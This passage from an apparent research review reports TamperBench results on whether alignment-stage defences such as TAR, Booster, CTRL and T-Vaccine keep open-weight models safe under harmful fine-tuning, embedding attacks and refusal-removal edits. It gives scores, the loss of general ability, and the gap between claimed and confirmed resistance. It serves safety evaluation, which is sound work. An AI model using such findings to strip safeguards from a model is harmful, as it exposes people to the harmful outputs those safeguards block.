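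The TAR defence also reduced the model's ability, as described earlier. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap comes from format, because 22% of the TAR model's replies did not include an answer letter. When Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the replies more leniently, the score rose to 0.24, still far below the 0.40 or more of the other four defended models. A model this weak is also less likely to give specific and convincing answers, which lowers its StrongREJECT score without making its refusals any stronger.

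The same difficulty applies to the smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84. The smaller model looks more resistant mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing; the two refused about equally often (12% and 10%).

Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. The chat versions of Qwen3 were generally a little less harmful after tampering than their base versions, while the chat versions of Llama-3 were more harmful. Llama's chat and base versions refused at similar rates, but the chat versions had learned to follow instructions better and gave more useful answers to harmful requests.

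A smaller experiment suggests that larger models are no more resistant. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning on 64 examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter models from the same families had scored 0.81 and 0.83, respectively.

### Seven defences rebuilt from their papers

The released models cover only five defences on one base model. Hossain and colleagues therefore rebuilt seven alignment-stage defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, producing 21 more models. Two of the methods are new here. CTRL rewrites training data into text that the model finds easier to predict, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. RSN-Tune finds the individual units in the network that respond consistently to harmful requests, excludes those needed for ordinary tasks, and trains the model to refuse by updating only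 the remaining ones.

A defence might fail in such a test because of a faulty reimplementation, so TamperBench first checked each one in a setting closer to the one its developers had used. The table shows these checks beside the results under the full set of attacks. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are StrongREJECT scores, and "average" means the average over malicious attacks.

| Defence | Check in a milder setting | Under the full set of attacks |
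|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.18 → 0.03 after LoRA fine-tuning | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| CRL | Gradient-search success 15% → 5% | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| RSN-Tune | No effect, even with the original code | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| SDD | Withstood training on 10 harmful examples | Average within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
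| CTRL | 0.58 → 0.37 after LoRA fine-tuning | Average at least 0.70 on Llama; general ability collapsed |
| T-Vaccine | 7% harmful answers (15% in the original paper) | Average at least 0.70 on Llama; general ability collapsed |
| TAR | 0.76 → 0.72 over five of its developers' attacks | Average 0.85 → 0.79 on one model; no effect on the other two |

The two models in the first four rows are Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Every rebuilt defence except RSN-Tune had at least some effect in the milder setting, so mistakes in the code probably don't explain most of the failures. The strength of the attacks is a better explanation.

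CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of the two Llama models from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, slightly worse than guessing. The 10% rule hardly constrains an attacker here, because the scores could barely fall any further. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data, without CTRL's rewriting, did the same kind of damage, so the defences were not entirely at fault, and the data or training settings were probably to blame. The T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness only after a customer had fine-tuned the model on one narrow task, so a general loss before that point might have gone unnoticed.

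### A weaker attack and a tuned defence

The main comparison used the settings recommended in each defence's paper, with a few changes, while the attacker could choose the best of 40 trials. Hossain and colleagues also ran a second experiment that was more favourable to the defender. They limited a LoRA attack to at most 64 training steps, with only 2% of the data harmful. They also tuned two defences, Booster and a simplified TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64, against the strongest version of this weakened attack. They then searched again for the strongest attack on each tuned defence.

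Under the weakened attack, a tuned Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, which is close to complete protection. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the side effects. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with the recommended settings and by 8 with the tuned ones. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82.

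Different test conditions largely explain why TamperBench's results differ from those in the papers that introduced the defences. Booster and T-Vaccine were designed for a fine-tuning service, and their original tests used a low, fixed learning rate and mostly harmless data. TamperBench's main attacks assume an open-weight model and an attacker who uses only harmful data and tries many settings. A defence can therefore do well in its original tests and fail in TamperBench's, with both results being correct.

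TAR's results are harder to excuse, because Tamirisa and colleagues designed it for open-weight models. However, they limited their claims to attackers with modest computing power, and described TAR as the first method to withstand the attacks they had considered. Qi and colleagues compare such limited claims to the ratings of safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe will resist an expert with a particular set of tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful to a buyer who knows what it covers, and developers could likewise state which kinds of tampering a defence should resist and for how long.

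The amount of harmful data can't fully explain the difference between the results, though, because the Booster paper reported a clear benefit when a fifth of the data was harmful, ten times the share in the weakened attack. The attacker's freedom to choose settings probably matters at least as much. The defender also had an unusual advantage in this experiment, because the search tuned each defence against the same kind of attack it would then face. A real developer has to choose the defence's settings before knowing the attack, and Booster's results depend heavily on those settings.

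### What the benchmark leaves out

TamperBench tests only alignment-stage defences meant to preserve refusals. Its results don't apply to methods such as Safe LoRA or Lisa, which a fine-tuning service applies during or after training, or to models that never learned the dangerous material, like the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance*. TamperBench also omits several of the alignment-stage defences in earlier sections, including RepNoise, SEAM, Antibody and Patcher.

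TamperBench's main experiments use models with up to eight billion parameters, and it tests two larger models against only one or two kinds of attack. Neither of the larger models had a special defence, so there is no evidence on whether these defences would work better at that size. The toolkit has a test of over-refusal, but the published comparisons don't include its results.

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (2026), an announcement of the findings, describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models and reports that their safeguards could all be defeated. This description is loose, because five are research versions with added defences and several others are base models that had few safeguards to begin with.

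The benchmark may also miss easier attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or activations much more easily, without changing the weights. Only one of TamperBench's nine attacks, the embedding attack, works this way. None removes the refusal signal by editing the weights, which succeeded against SEAM and TAR in the abliteration experiments.

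### Claimed and confirmed resistance

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review published in March 2026, notes that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps, and they usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

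These two figures are in different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A training step normally uses a batch of examples, so 300 steps at 32 examples each would involve 9,600 examples, though some might be repeats. TamperBench's account of an earlier version of the review gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap seem larger. For TAR, the units do match. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. In the published version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds, in line with the outside estimate.

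Even a defence that survived thousands of steps might not hinder attackers much. According to the review, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is still unclear whether attackers would struggle to find suitable training data. The review suggests building stronger defences by training against a wider range of tampering, and by applying resistance training for much longer or during pretraining.

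Few developers run such tests on their own models. According to the review, OpenAI's gpt-oss was then the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.
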